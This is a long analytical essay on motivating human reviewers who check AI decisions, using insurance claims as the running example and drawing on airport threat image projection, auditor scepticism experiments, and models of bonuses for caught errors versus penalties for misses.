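If the insurer introduces a bonus for all its reviewers at once, comparing catch rates before and after may not show whether the bonus made them catch more errors, because scores can change for reasons unrelated to effort. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, tests its screeners' skills every year. The share who passed at the first attempt dipped in 2010, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office. TSA officials attributed the dip to stricter marking by their own staff, who had taken over from a contractor that year.

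A fairer test gives the bonus to some teams and not to others, and lets chance decide which. Whole teams are better than individuals, because people who sit together compare pay and swap advice. The trial could run as follows:

1. Plant errors in every team's queue at the same rate for a few weeks, to measure catch rates before anything changes.
2. Draw lots to decide which teams get the bonus.
3. Go on planting errors in both groups at the same rate, and tell both groups so.
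4. Have people who don't know which team a file came from reread a random sample of approvals and flags.
5. Compare the catch rates, false flags, real misses and time per file that the insurer decided on beforehand.

Both groups need planted errors because planting alone may make people more attentive. If only the bonus teams had them, the insurer couldn't tell the effect of the bonus from the effect of the planting. The rereading is needed because the bonus might improve scores on planted errors but not on real ones.

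Members of a team resemble one another, so 40 cases from one team carry less information than 40 from unrelated people. If 5% of the variation in catching errors lies between teams, those 40 cases carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. Each group then needs about six teams to reach the equivalent of 80 independent cases. Adding more cases per team helps little, because no team can count for more than 20 independent cases. A small insurer with four teams could instead introduce the bonus one team at a time, in random order, and treat the result as suggestive.

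The trial should last a few months, because a new bonus attracts attention for a week or two whatever its long-run effect. If the bonus works, the insurer can then extend it to the remaining teams, so that nobody permanently loses out because of the draw.

### Threat images at airports

Airports have more experience with planted errors than any other workplace described here. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. Orrd (2000), in *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that inserted fake guns and explosives into the images. The agency's scientific adviser on security said the idea was about ten years old but PCs had only recently become powerful enough. TSA later used the same method, called threat image projection, to keep officers focused, evaluate individuals and shape training,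 according to its archived page *Threat Image Projection*.

When a screener spots a projected threat, the machine tells her at once that it was a test. Managers look at the results monthly, and a TSA screener whose score falls below a target must take remedial training, according to GAO. TSA also uses the results to maintain its image library. It may replace images that nearly everyone spots with harder ones, and it reassesses images that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. Many airports in the European Union make low-scoring screeners retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

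The evidence that threat images improve detection is encouraging but incomplete. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted threat images, compared with airports that hadn't. They don't say how the airports came to adopt the system, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed. US performance data are secret, so independent checks are difficult.

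Becker and colleagues provide better evidence on the mechanism in four laboratory experiments in which students looked for a rare letter among similar ones. In one condition, the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, and usually showed the students afterwards where it was. They measured performance only on the ordinary trials. The planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% in an experiment with 32 students, and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another with 81. False alarms stayed very rare, so the students weren't simply guessing "target" more often.

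The students received course credit, with no bonus for finding targets. Planted errors may therefore raise the detection rate even without an incentive to find them. Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to people believing that targets are more common. Feedback also improved accuracy, although the planted targets helped even without it. The researchers recommend immediate feedback, especially on misses, partly because someone who overlooks a planted target doesn't otherwise learn that it was there.

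An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University supports the same conclusion. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, people watching simulated surveillance video for two hours failed to detect threats correctly about 45% of the time when there were two threats, but 25% of the time when there were 25.

An insurer would probably see a smaller gain. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted trials made up one in six of the total and raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Few employers could plant that many errors, and a misread exclusion clause doesn't stand out visually.

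### Finding planted errors and missing real ones

Becker and colleagues also found the main weakness of the method. In one experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, for example, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the more its detection rate rose. Eye-tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often.

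Claims reviewers could develop the same habit. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught mixed-up digits far more often than errors that required knowledge of the rules. An insurer that planted only mixed-up digits might record a high catch rate and train its reviewers to look at the digits. Insurers should plant each type of error about as often as it occurs, with extra cases of any type that does serious harm.

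Reviewers may also recognise planted files by something unrelated to the error. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected threats from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% looked wrong, for example because the object seemed to pass through another one or because no terrorist would hide it there. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose, but they warn that screeners might start looking for flaws in the image instead of weapons.

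A few recognisable planted cases can considerably weaken the incentive to check the rest. Suppose half of the planted claims have old dates, and the reviewer spots them at a glance. Only about 2.6% of the files that look ordinary are then planted. If the software makes hardly any errors, she would need a bonus of about $56 to check those files, so at $32.50 she approves them unread. The insurer sees her catch nearly half of the planted errors, without knowing that she misses all the real ones.

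Yin, Su and Li also model this case. In their model, a reviewer's effort on an ordinary file depends on how likely she thinks it is to be planted. If she is unsure, she still works, though less hard. If she can identify every planted file before making an effort, she has no reason to look at the others. An insurer can test for this by asking a few reviewers to guess which files in a mixed batch are planted. If they do much better than chance, the insurer needs new planted files.

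Tests are especially hard to keep secret when local managers run them. TSA has also sent people through checkpoints with forbidden items, usually with local staff organising the test. GAO reports that when TSA hired a contractor to repeat this at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in the earlier local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

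High scores on threat images are also limited evidence that screeners will stop real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at the European airport they studied spotted 88% of projected threats, and earlier studies reported 80% to 90%. But screeners missed weapons and explosives in nearly all of the US undercover tests that became public in 2015, according to Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*. The results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different airports and the undercover tests also probed equipment and procedures, as GAO points out. Still, they suggest that stopping a real weapon takes more than the ability to spot a projected one.

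### Keeping planted errors away from real people

A planted refusal could reach a claimant if the reviewer misses it, whereas missing a projected image of a gun in airport screening doesn't put a real gun on an aircraft. If 20 reviewers each see five planted errors a day and miss one, 20 wrong decisions will go out every day unless something stops them. The insurer should use copies of closed cases rather than live claims, and automatically block every planted decision before it takes effect, whatever the reviewer does. Somebody should also count the planted files each evening and account for all of them.

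For software changes, the employer has to keep the planted fault out of any program that customers use, even if every reviewer approves the change. This is harder than stopping a letter, because other developers may build on the change within hours. Planting the fault in a separate copy of the program is safer, as long as the copy looks the same to the reviewer.

The insurer also has to keep planted files out of its records. If it counts them as real errors, it will think its software is much worse than it is, and if it uses reviewers' flags to retrain the software, the training data will include errors the software never made.

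### Avoiding resentment

Reviewers may see planted errors as a trap. TSA's screeners complained that parts of their annual test caused unnecessary anxiety and made them perform worse. In 2015, TSA split the test into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs, and pass rates then improved. The easier conditions would have raised pass rates even if anxiety had played no role, but staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted considered the changes an improvement.

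Becker and colleagues report that some baggage screeners say threat images make their work more engaging, so reviewers won't necessarily resent planted errors. The insurer should tell reviewers about the scheme, how often it plants errors and what it does with the results. Telling them doesn't weaken the incentive, which works only if they know about the planted errors. American Banker reports that Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests sharing anonymous results with the whole team. That seems sensible for a trial, but the insurer would need each reviewer's score to pay individual bonuses.

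The employer also has to keep the tests running. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of US airports reported no threat-image results. TSA blamed new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, and old ones that couldn't send their results automatically. It had no procedure for noticing the gaps. According to GAO, TSA issued new instructions and a handbook in October 2016.

### Warning signs in review data

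Between tests, an employer can monitor the data that reviewers already produce. In *Human review*, the UK's ICO asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why, and to document how they select decisions for sampling and how many they sample. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Regulators have long objected to reviewers who "routinely" apply an automated recommendation, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains. But almost every sign of careless review also has an innocent explanation.

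| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any flags | The software is accurate | Reread a random sample of approvals |
| Approvals faster than anyone could read the file | She read several files first and approved them together | See whether she opened the documents |
| Fewer flags late in the day | Easier files arrive in the afternoon | Send files out in random order |
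| No more flags after an update made the software worse | The new errors are harder to see | Plant copies of the new errors |
| Good scores on planted errors but many real misses | The second reviewers are stricter than the rules | Have a third person decide the disputed files |

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who work with AI agents, found similar ambiguity. A short exchange with an agent may mean that the person isn't paying attention or that she described the task well, and a long one may consist of automatic requests for corrections. The researchers therefore combined several measures, including where people looked and how well the task turned out. They also used silent failures, in which nothing on the screen indicates a problem, to test whether people would start checking without a prompt. A planted error in a claims queue tests the same thing in reviewers.

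Speed and confidence are particularly unreliable measures of a reviewer's accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that showed people what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. An insurer that judged the display by time per file, or by asking reviewers whether they liked it, would have considered it a success.

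Confidence can still be useful when combined with planted errors. Coney recommends asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output, and comparing their answers with their accuracy. A reviewer who is sure of her approvals but misses half of the planted errors probably doesn't know she has a problem, so the insurer should show her the errors she missed before it changes her pay.

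## Choosing between rewards for catches and penalties for misses

An employer that can tell which decisions were wrong can pay reviewers for the errors they catch, penalise them for the errors they miss, or do both. A dollar of reward and a dollar of penalty have the same effect on a reviewer who cares only about her average gains and losses, but one scheme can cost the employer 60 times as much as another.

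### Why a reward and a penalty can have the same effect

Joshua Holstein and colleagues derive a version of this equivalence in *When Thinking Pays Off*, using the model described earlier in which a person either accepts an AI's answer or solves the task herself. She gains γ (gamma) if the outcome is correct and loses β (beta) if it is incorrect, and solving the task costs her an effort of λ (lambda). If the AI is right with probability P_AI, accepting its answer is worth P_AI·(γ + β) − β to her. If she is right with probability P_H, solving the task is worth P_H·(γ + β) − β − λ. The separate β appears in both expressions and cancels out, so she accepts the AI's answer if

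P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Only the sum of the reward and the penalty affects the reviewer's choice. A $10 reward with no penalty leads to the same choice as a $10 penalty with no reward, or $5 of each.

Their reward goes to every correct decision, including those the AI got right by itself. But a bonus paid only for catches can also replace a penalty. In the claims example, the error rate is 2%, the reviewer notices 80% of the errors in files she checks, a check costs her $1 and a flag costs her $7.50. Without a bonus, she approves files unread unless the expected penalty per miss exceeds $70. If the insurer pays her a bonus B for each confirmed catch, she checks when B plus the expected penalty exceeds $70. A bonus just over $70 is therefore enough without a penalty, and a bonus just over $40 is enough with an expected penalty of $30. As with a penalty alone, she does better by flagging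 every file if the total exceeds about $1,595.

Penalties are no cheaper for the insurer than bonuses if reviewers can easily find other work, because it has to raise salaries to keep them. With a $70 bonus, a careful reviewer earns an average of $112 a day in bonuses, or $1.12 per file, which just covers the cost of her checks and flags. With an expected penalty of $70 instead, she bears that cost herself and loses another $28 a day over errors she overlooks. The insurer then has to raise her salary by $140 a day to leave her equally well off. If the penalties are fines, it gets $28 back and the net cost is again $112. If they are warnings or dismissals, it gets nothing back and the net cost is $140.

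### What a reviewer can lose

The equivalence no longer holds when the penalty is more than the insurer can take from the reviewer. Suppose the insurer pays her by the file and can withhold only the pay for the file she got wrong. If every miss is discovered, this is the same as paying for correct results, and the pay has to be $70 per file. If only one miss in ten is discovered, it has to be $700.

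| Scheme | Amount at p = 2% | Cost per day | Amount at p = 0.2% | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each catch | $70 | $112 | $632.50 | $101 |
| Pay per file, forfeited on a miss, all misses discovered | $70 | About $7,000 | $632.50 | About $63,000 |
| Pay per file, forfeited on a miss, one in ten discovered | $700 | About $70,000 | $6,325 | About $630,000 |

The catch bonus is cheap because the insurer pays it on only 1.6 files a day, instead of nearly all 100.

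Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* advises companies to reward oversight explicitly and warns that they otherwise "either overpay for supervision or quietly lose it". The table suggests that they can also overpay by rewarding the wrong thing.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models how this overpayment arises in investment projects. A worker shares a project's tasks with a machine and gets paid if the project succeeds. A better machine makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, so motivating the worker costs more. Colliard and Zhao call this the free-riding effect. A rent is what the worker earns beyond compensation for effort. At $70 per correct file, the claims reviewer's rent would be about $68.60 per file. In an extension of the model where workers can secretly hand tasks to the machine, their rents are even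 higher than in the original.

### Why the impossibility theorems don't cover a catch bonus

The daily cost of the catch bonus falls slightly as the software approaches perfection, even though the theorems in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* seem to rule out any affordable payment. The theorems cover only pay that depends on whether the final output is correct. That kind of pay has to treat a right refusal that the reviewer approves the same as a wrong one that she corrects, because the final decision is correct in both cases. A catch bonus pays only for the correction, which requires the insurer to know that the software was wrong.

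In the notation of Yin, Su and Li, a person who makes effort e corrects an AI error with probability q(e), at a cost of c(e) to herself. If she receives a bonus B for each catch and values money at face value, she increases her effort until

p · B · q′(e) = c′(e).

To sustain effort e, the bonus for each caught error must equal c′(e) / (p·q′(e)), where p is the error rate, q(e) is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and c(e) is the cost of the reviewer's effort. The bonus must rise tenfold when the error rate falls tenfold, but the insurer pays it on only a share p·q(e) of files. The expected cost per file is therefore q(e)·c′(e) / q′(e), which doesn't depend on the error rate. In the simplest illustration, where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, sustaining 80% of full effort costs 0.64 units per file.

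This calculation extends Yin, Su and Li's model and isn't one of their theorems. The closest published equivalent appears to be their bonus for planted errors, which also pays a person only when the AI was wrong. Their version is more practical when errors are very rare, because few reviewers would read carefully for years in the hope of a single payment.

### Dismissal as a penalty for many files at once

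A penalty can be larger than the pay for one file. A reviewer who may lose her job over a miss has the same job at stake on every file, so the insurer doesn't have to pay for the threat 100 times a day. If one miss in ten is discovered, losing the job has to cost her $700. Six days without work at $120 a day would cost her $720, so for many people the threat of dismissal is large enough.

Careful reviewers miss errors too. A reviewer who checks all 100 files overlooks 0.4 errors a day, and if one in ten is discovered, she has a discovered miss about every 25 working days. If the insurer dismisses reviewers after one discovered miss, it loses 63% of its careful reviewers in that time. Someone who reads nothing has a discovered miss about every five days, so the rule removes careless reviewers faster, but hardly anyone stays for long.

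This also weakens the threat, because a job that a careful person expects to lose within weeks isn't worth much to her. For it to be worth $700 over 25 days, it must be better than her alternatives by $28 a day, after allowing for the effort of checking. The insurer therefore pays her, as extra salary, the same $28 a day that a fine would take from her on average. That is far less than $7,000 a day, but the insurer also has to find and train a replacement every five weeks.

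Counting misses over a longer period is fairer. Over 50 working days, a careful reviewer averages two discovered misses, and one who reads nothing averages ten. If the insurer set a limit of five misses, it would dismiss about 93% of those who read nothing and less than 2% of the careful ones. At an error rate of 0.2%, though, the averages are 0.2 and one, and no threshold separates the two groups well. The insurer could also judge how a reviewer checked a file instead of counting her misses.

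### Risk, recruitment and hidden misses

Most people dislike uncertain pay, and which scheme is riskier for the reviewer depends on how often misses are discovered. In 25 working days, she makes about 40 catches and earns about $2,800 in bonuses, an amount that typically varies by $440. With a penalty of $700 and one miss in ten discovered, she expects to lose $700 over the same period, but she has a 37% chance of losing nothing and a 26% chance of losing $1,400 or more. If every miss were discovered, a $70 penalty would give the same incentive, and her losses would typically vary by only about $220. With these figures, penalties are riskier than bonuses when fewer than one miss in four is discovered, which is probably the usual situation in claims review.

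Bonuses for catches become riskier for the reviewer as the software improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching nothing in two working weeks, however carefully she reads. If an insurer had moved most of her salary into the bonus, she would earn very little for those two weeks, which minimum-wage law may forbid. Planting errors for her to catch would reduce this risk.

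The two schemes may also attract different people. With a $70 bonus, someone who notices 90% of errors gains $12.50 a day by checking, after her costs, while someone who notices 60% would lose $25 and so doesn't check. The bonus therefore gives people who are good at finding errors a reason to apply. A penalty deters anyone who expects to incur it, including careful people who know they aren't perfect, and may leave the insurer with applicants who overestimate their accuracy. There is little direct evidence on reviewers, but *When Thinking Pays Off* cites a study by Patel and colleagues in which financial rewards changed who entered online design contests.

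A penalty also gives reviewers a reason to hide their mistakes. Suppose the claims reviewer realises that she approved a wrong refusal the day before. If she reports it, the claimant gets the right decision and she loses $700. If she says nothing, she has a 10% chance of losing $700. Her colleagues may also be reluctant to report a miss that would cost her a week's wages. The insurer can avoid this by waiving the penalty for misses that reviewers report themselves before anyone complains. But it shouldn't pay the full catch bonus for these reports, because reviewers could then approve a wrong decision on purpose and collect the bonus for reporting it later.

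Catch bonuses can also lead reviewers to keep quiet about the software faults that cause the errors. If a reviewer discovers that the software misreads a certain exclusion clause and makes five errors a week because of it, she can earn $350 a week until someone repairs the fault. The insurer would much rather hear about the clause, so it should pay separately, and generously, for reports that lead to a repair.

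### Confirming a catch

A catch bonus requires somebody to decide whether each flag was right. This takes much less work than looking for misses, because the flag shows where to look. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 files a day and flags three. A senior colleague who spends ten minutes on each flag needs half an hour. To look for misses, the colleague would have to reread the other 97 files. That would take about six and a half hours, and the colleague would still overlook some errors.

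The person who confirms catches shouldn't have a stake in the answer. A manager whose budget pays for the bonuses has a reason to reject catches, as does the team that maintains the software, while a friend of the reviewer may be tempted to accept them. An insurer can reduce both problems by having someone from another team decide the claim from scratch, without seeing the software's decision or the reviewer's name. For software changes, a test that fails because of the fault can often confirm the catch.

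Mistaken rejections make the bonus less effective. If the confirming colleague wrongly rejects a quarter of her catches, the bonus has to rise from $70 to about $93 to make checking worthwhile. Competent people can also disagree about some claims. Reviewers will soon stop flagging such claims if they never get paid for them, so the insurer should decide in advance how to treat a flag that is defensible but not clearly right.

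### Charging for false flags

The $7.50 cost of a flag discourages reviewers from flagging files at random. If the insurer abolishes the form and the arguments, flagging becomes free and a bonus of $62.50 is enough to make checking worthwhile. But a reviewer can then flag every file unread and collect the bonus on the 2% that are wrong, which averages $1.25 per file. If she checks properly, she earns $1 per file in bonuses, which only covers the $1 cost of checking.

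A charge of about $1.28 per false flag cancels out this $1.25 gain, because she pays it on 98% of files when she flags everything. The charge needed hardly changes when the software improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the bonus rises to $625 but errors are ten times rarer, so the gain from flagging everything is still $1.25 and a charge of about $1.25 removes it.

This small charge stops blind flagging but doesn't make reviewers selective. A reviewer who gains $62.50 for a correct flag and loses $1.28 for a false one profits on average from flagging any file she thinks has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. That is the average chance, so even a slight oddity justifies a flag. If the insurer wants her to flag only files with at least a 20% chance of being wrong, the charge has to be a quarter of the bonus, or about $15.60. If a careful reviewer still raises one false flag a day, the bonus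 must rise to about $74 and the charge to about $18.50 for checking to remain worthwhile.

A charge of that size penalises the reviewer for reasonable doubts. At the 20% threshold, four out of five flags are false, even though the insurer wants her to raise all of them. It may be better to charge nothing for a flag with a sensible reason, and a lot for one with no reason or a reason that the file plainly contradicts. Someone then has to judge the reasons, and research on auditors suggests that supervisors do this badly once they know how the case turned out.

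In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019) asked auditors to evaluate junior staff who had been appropriately sceptical. The evaluators rewarded staff whose doubts uncovered a misstatement in the accounts and penalised those whose doubts uncovered nothing. The researchers, who were repeating an earlier study, also tried and failed to correct this bias. In other work, Brazel and co-authors found that supervisors didn't reward fruitless doubt even when the auditor had got approval before investigating. A claims insurer could try having the colleague judge the reviewer's reason before anyone has worked out the right decision. The result then couldn't sway the colleague, although this remedy would need testing too.

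### An experiment with fixed and targeted bonuses

In their model, Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus θ (theta) for anyone who solves a task independently and gets it right. If θ equals λ/P_H, it exactly offsets the effort, and the person accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as accurate as she is. With a larger bonus, she will do some tasks herself that the AI would have done better.

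The participants were 180 US residents recruited through the online platform Prolific and divided equally among three pay schemes. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. If they chose to classify it themselves, the AI's answer disappeared from the screen.

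The group without a bonus earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Those with a fixed bonus earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 pence if they had solved it themselves. Those with a targeted bonus also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had solved it themselves on an image where the AI's confidence was low. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 from these payments. The researchers chose ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better.

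| Result | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people and AI do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Correct where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
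| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often. With the targeted bonus, they accepted it on 10% of the images that carried a bonus and 45% of the others. They also became less willing to accept it on images where the AI was better than they were.

The effects on accuracy are much less certain. The paper reports that the one-point gain from the targeted bonus is highly significant, with a t-value of 5.04. But the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, that would give a t-value of about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance. The method of weighting participants probably explains the discrepancy. The gain of more than seven points on images where people do better is the most promising result in the table, but by the same rough calculation it also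 falls short of the usual standard of significance.

Holstein and colleagues argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, since accuracy rose significantly only where a bonus was available. But it rose 1.3 points on those images and 1.0 on the others, a tiny difference. People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images. Multiplying the averages gives them roughly 15 correct answers each, compared with 16 for people without a bonus and 17 for those with the fixed one. An employer that needs the whole queue finished would have to allow for the slower pace.

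The copied answers show the risk of rewarding the appearance of independent work. Several participants wrote that they chose to solve a task even when they agreed with the AI, because solving paid more. The measure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since two correct answers always match and people who solve more images will match the AI more often. But given the comments, some people almost certainly chose to solve tasks just for the money.

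None of the three groups earned anything specifically for catching an error. The bonus rewarded independent correct answers, including those that agreed with the AI. The equivalent in claims review would be paying a reviewer whenever she ticked "I decided this myself" on a file that turned out to be correct, and she could collect that payment on 98% of files without reading them. A reviewer can't earn a catch bonus by copying the software, because she would never flag anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a catch bonus would work, but its targeted version supports offering bonuses where the software is weak.

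### Rewarding auditors for doubts that find nothing

Auditors face a similar problem to claims reviewers, because most of the warning signs they investigate have innocent explanations. Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Rech Schaefer use the term "costly skepticism" for appropriate doubt that takes time or annoys the client but uncovers no misstatement. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes their three experiments on whether rewarding costly skepticism makes auditors more sceptical later.

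An earlier working paper, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, describes the experiment with 112 auditors from one international firm in detail. Each read that they had investigated something suspicious in a client's accounts, gone over budget, irritated the client and found nothing. A random half then received the rating "exceeded expectations" from their manager, and the rest received "met expectations". Both groups next examined the sales of another part of the company. Reported sales had grown by 9%, but figures such as the number of customer accounts had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version. The auditors had to say whether the sales figure needed more investigation.

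Among auditors without the higher rating, 35% wanted to investigate the mildest discrepancy and 70% the most severe. Those with the higher rating had noticed the discrepancy, but its severity hardly affected their choice, and only 44% wanted to investigate the worst case. The working paper attributes this to a wish to "quit while you're ahead" among auditors who saw their good rating as luck and didn't want to risk it.

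NC State says that rewarded auditors were less likely to act on warning signs, but the working paper found no overall difference between the two halves of the sample. The gap in the severe case is large, but with about 18 auditors in each group, it could be due to chance. The evidence for the explanation is indirect. Auditors who thought the rating put them further ahead of their colleagues were less inclined to investigate, but the researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it at random.

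The later experiments suggest that the surprise of a reward causes the problem, not the reward itself. According to NC State, 36 professional auditors in the second experiment responded like those in the first, while 52 graduate students, who hadn't yet learned that such rewards were unusual, became more likely to investigate after a reward. In the third experiment, half of the 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism, and this produced a larger increase in investigation.

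An insurer that has complained about false flags for years therefore shouldn't expect much from praising one of them. Reviewers need to see the same response many times before they believe it. Supervisors also need a reason to keep giving that response. In a survey of 127 auditors for the working paper, those who expected their own superiors to reward them for a subordinate's costly scepticism evaluated that subordinate more favourably. According to another NC State release, auditors who had worked in teams that encouraged questions were also more likely to reward appropriate scepticism. A claims supervisor whose bonus depends on files closed per hour probably won't praise a reviewer for a thoughtful false flag.

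Even consistent rewards may fail if most of a reviewer's doubts prove unfounded. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, gave practising auditors warnings from data analysis tools. Consistent rewards made the auditors more sceptical, but not when a high share of the warnings were false. The same could happen in a claims queue where most of the invoices the software marks as suspicious are fine. More accurate warnings might then help more than a larger reward for following them up.

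### Presenting the same payment as a loss

If people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, an employer might get more effort by paying a bonus in advance and taking it back for poor work. Reward and penalty would then not be interchangeable, although they are in Holstein and colleagues' model. Tanjim Hossain and John List tested this in a Chinese electronics factory. *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012) reports that teams produced about 1% more when the company presented a bonus as something they could lose rather than gain.

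Later evidence suggests that even this small effect may be overstated. Paul Ferraro and Dustin Tracy (2022) combined the results of earlier studies in *A Reassessment of the Potential for Loss-Framed Incentive Contracts to Increase Productivity*. Presenting pay as money workers could lose raised productivity by a third of a standard deviation in laboratory experiments but hardly at all in field experiments. In their own experiment, most workers preferred the payment presented as a gain.

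A bonus for real catches is hard to present as a loss because the insurer doesn't know in the morning how many errors the queue contains. It does know how many errors it has planted. With five a day and a bonus of $32.50 for each, it could credit the reviewer with $162.50 each morning and deduct $32.50 for every planted error she misses. She would earn the same as under an ordinary bonus, but she would probably feel fined for falling into a trap. Presenting the bonus as a loss has an effect close to zero in the field, so it hardly seems worth the resentment or the need for legal advice on deductions from pay.

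### Promotion and recognition

Some employers can't pay individual bonuses, for instance because a collective agreement fixes salaries. They can offer promotion instead, but it is a weak substitute for a payment per catch. In the example, checking every file for a year of 250 working days costs the reviewer $28,000 in effort. If careful work raises her chance of promotion by ten percentage points, the promotion has to be worth $280,000 to her to justify that effort. Promotion can still help if checking takes her much less effort, or if she enjoys the work and needs only a small incentive.

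It can also make reviewers cautious. The reward in the auditors' experiment was a rating, not cash, and audit firms combine such ratings into an annual ranking that influences raises and promotions. An auditor who is ahead in the ranking may lose her place if she investigates and finds nothing. A reviewer keeps a $70 payment for a catch whatever happens on the next file. If an insurer does base promotions on reviewing, it should use reviewers' results on a year's planted errors rather than a supervisor's memory of who caused delays.

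Recognition is much cheaper. In *Employee Recognition and Performance* (2016), Christiane Bradler and colleagues hired more than 300 people to enter data for three hours and, after two hours, unexpectedly thanked some of them in public. Performance then rose, especially when only the best workers in a group were thanked, and most of the improvement came from people who hadn't been thanked. However, one hour of data entry is weak evidence of how reviewers would respond to being thanked repeatedly over a year. An insurer could make the praise more meaningful by telling a reviewer what happened to the claimant whose wrong refusal she caught, since she may otherwise never find out. It should also thank reviewers for well-reasoned flags that turn out to be false, because a catch bonus doesn't reward them.

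## Assigning blame for missed errors

An insurer that penalises reviewers for missed errors has to decide which ones are their fault. Suppose its software refuses to pay for a scan because the policy excludes routine screening. The claims reviewer reads the exclusion, sees "screening" on the invoice and approves the refusal. Two months later the claimant complains and encloses a letter from her doctor, who had ordered the scan because of a lump. The policy covers such scans, so the reviewer has missed an error.

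Under outcome accountability, the insurer judges reviewers by how their cases turned out, so this reviewer gets a warning. Under process accountability, it judges them by how they checked. She read both documents in the file and they agreed, so by this standard she did nothing wrong, and the insurer should find out why nobody had asked for the doctor's letter. A colleague who approves a similar refusal after two seconds and happens to be right keeps a clean record under outcome accountability but is faulted under process accountability for not checking properly.

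Outcome accountability takes less work, because managers can rely on complaints to find the cases and don't have to define a proper check. It also lets reviewers look for errors however they like. But it often punishes reviewers who did check. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 100 files a day, and nine check every file while the tenth reads none. If 2% of files contain an error and a check catches 80% of errors, the nine miss 3.6 errors a day between them and the tenth misses two. Nearly two-thirds of the missed errors come from reviewers who checked, so a manager who warns whoever signed the file behind the latest complaint will usually be warning a careful reviewer.

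### Auditors who were right to be suspicious

A supervisor who means to judge how well a reviewer checked a decision may end up judging the result instead. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by what happened afterwards, including things the person couldn't have known at the time.

The experiments by Brazel and colleagues on fruitless doubts, mentioned earlier, are an example. The first, in 2016, involved 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior auditors, and the repeat involved 89 more experienced seniors from two large firms. In the repeat, each senior assessed an imaginary junior called Sam. Sam had noticed that a division's revenue had grown by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%. He did extra tests and went well over his time budget. These details were the same in both versions of the case, but the tests had different results. In one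 version, they revealed that the company had booked revenue too early. In the other, the division had moved some work overseas, and the accounts were right.

The seniors rated Sam's performance from −5 to 5, where 0 meant he had met expectations. They gave him an average of 3.26 if he had found a misstatement and 1.65 if he hadn't. The corresponding ratings in 2016 were 3.18 and 1.69. The gap between finding a misstatement and not finding one is about as large as the typical spread among seniors' ratings.

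Calling this a penalty is slightly misleading, because Sam scored above expectations even when he found nothing. The seniors gave him some credit for his suspicion. But where firms rank auditors against each other, a lower rating still puts an auditor at a disadvantage, and he can't know in advance which of his suspicions will turn out to be justified.

Several obvious remedies failed. Neither prior approval of the extra work nor support from the client's audit committee removed the gap. In the repeat, half of the seniors also saw a note in the budget file that explained why Sam had been suspicious and cited the relevant auditing standards. When he had found nothing, seniors who saw the note rated him 1.67 and those who didn't rated him 1.63. About a fifth of the seniors later misremembered whether they had seen an explanation, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but there is no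 sign of a large one.

Sam's fruitless investigation resembles a well-reasoned false flag more than a miss. The experiment didn't test how supervisors judge someone who checked properly and still let an error through. Supervisors would probably be at least as harsh on that person as they were on Sam, since a miss can harm a claimant, while Sam only used up some hours.

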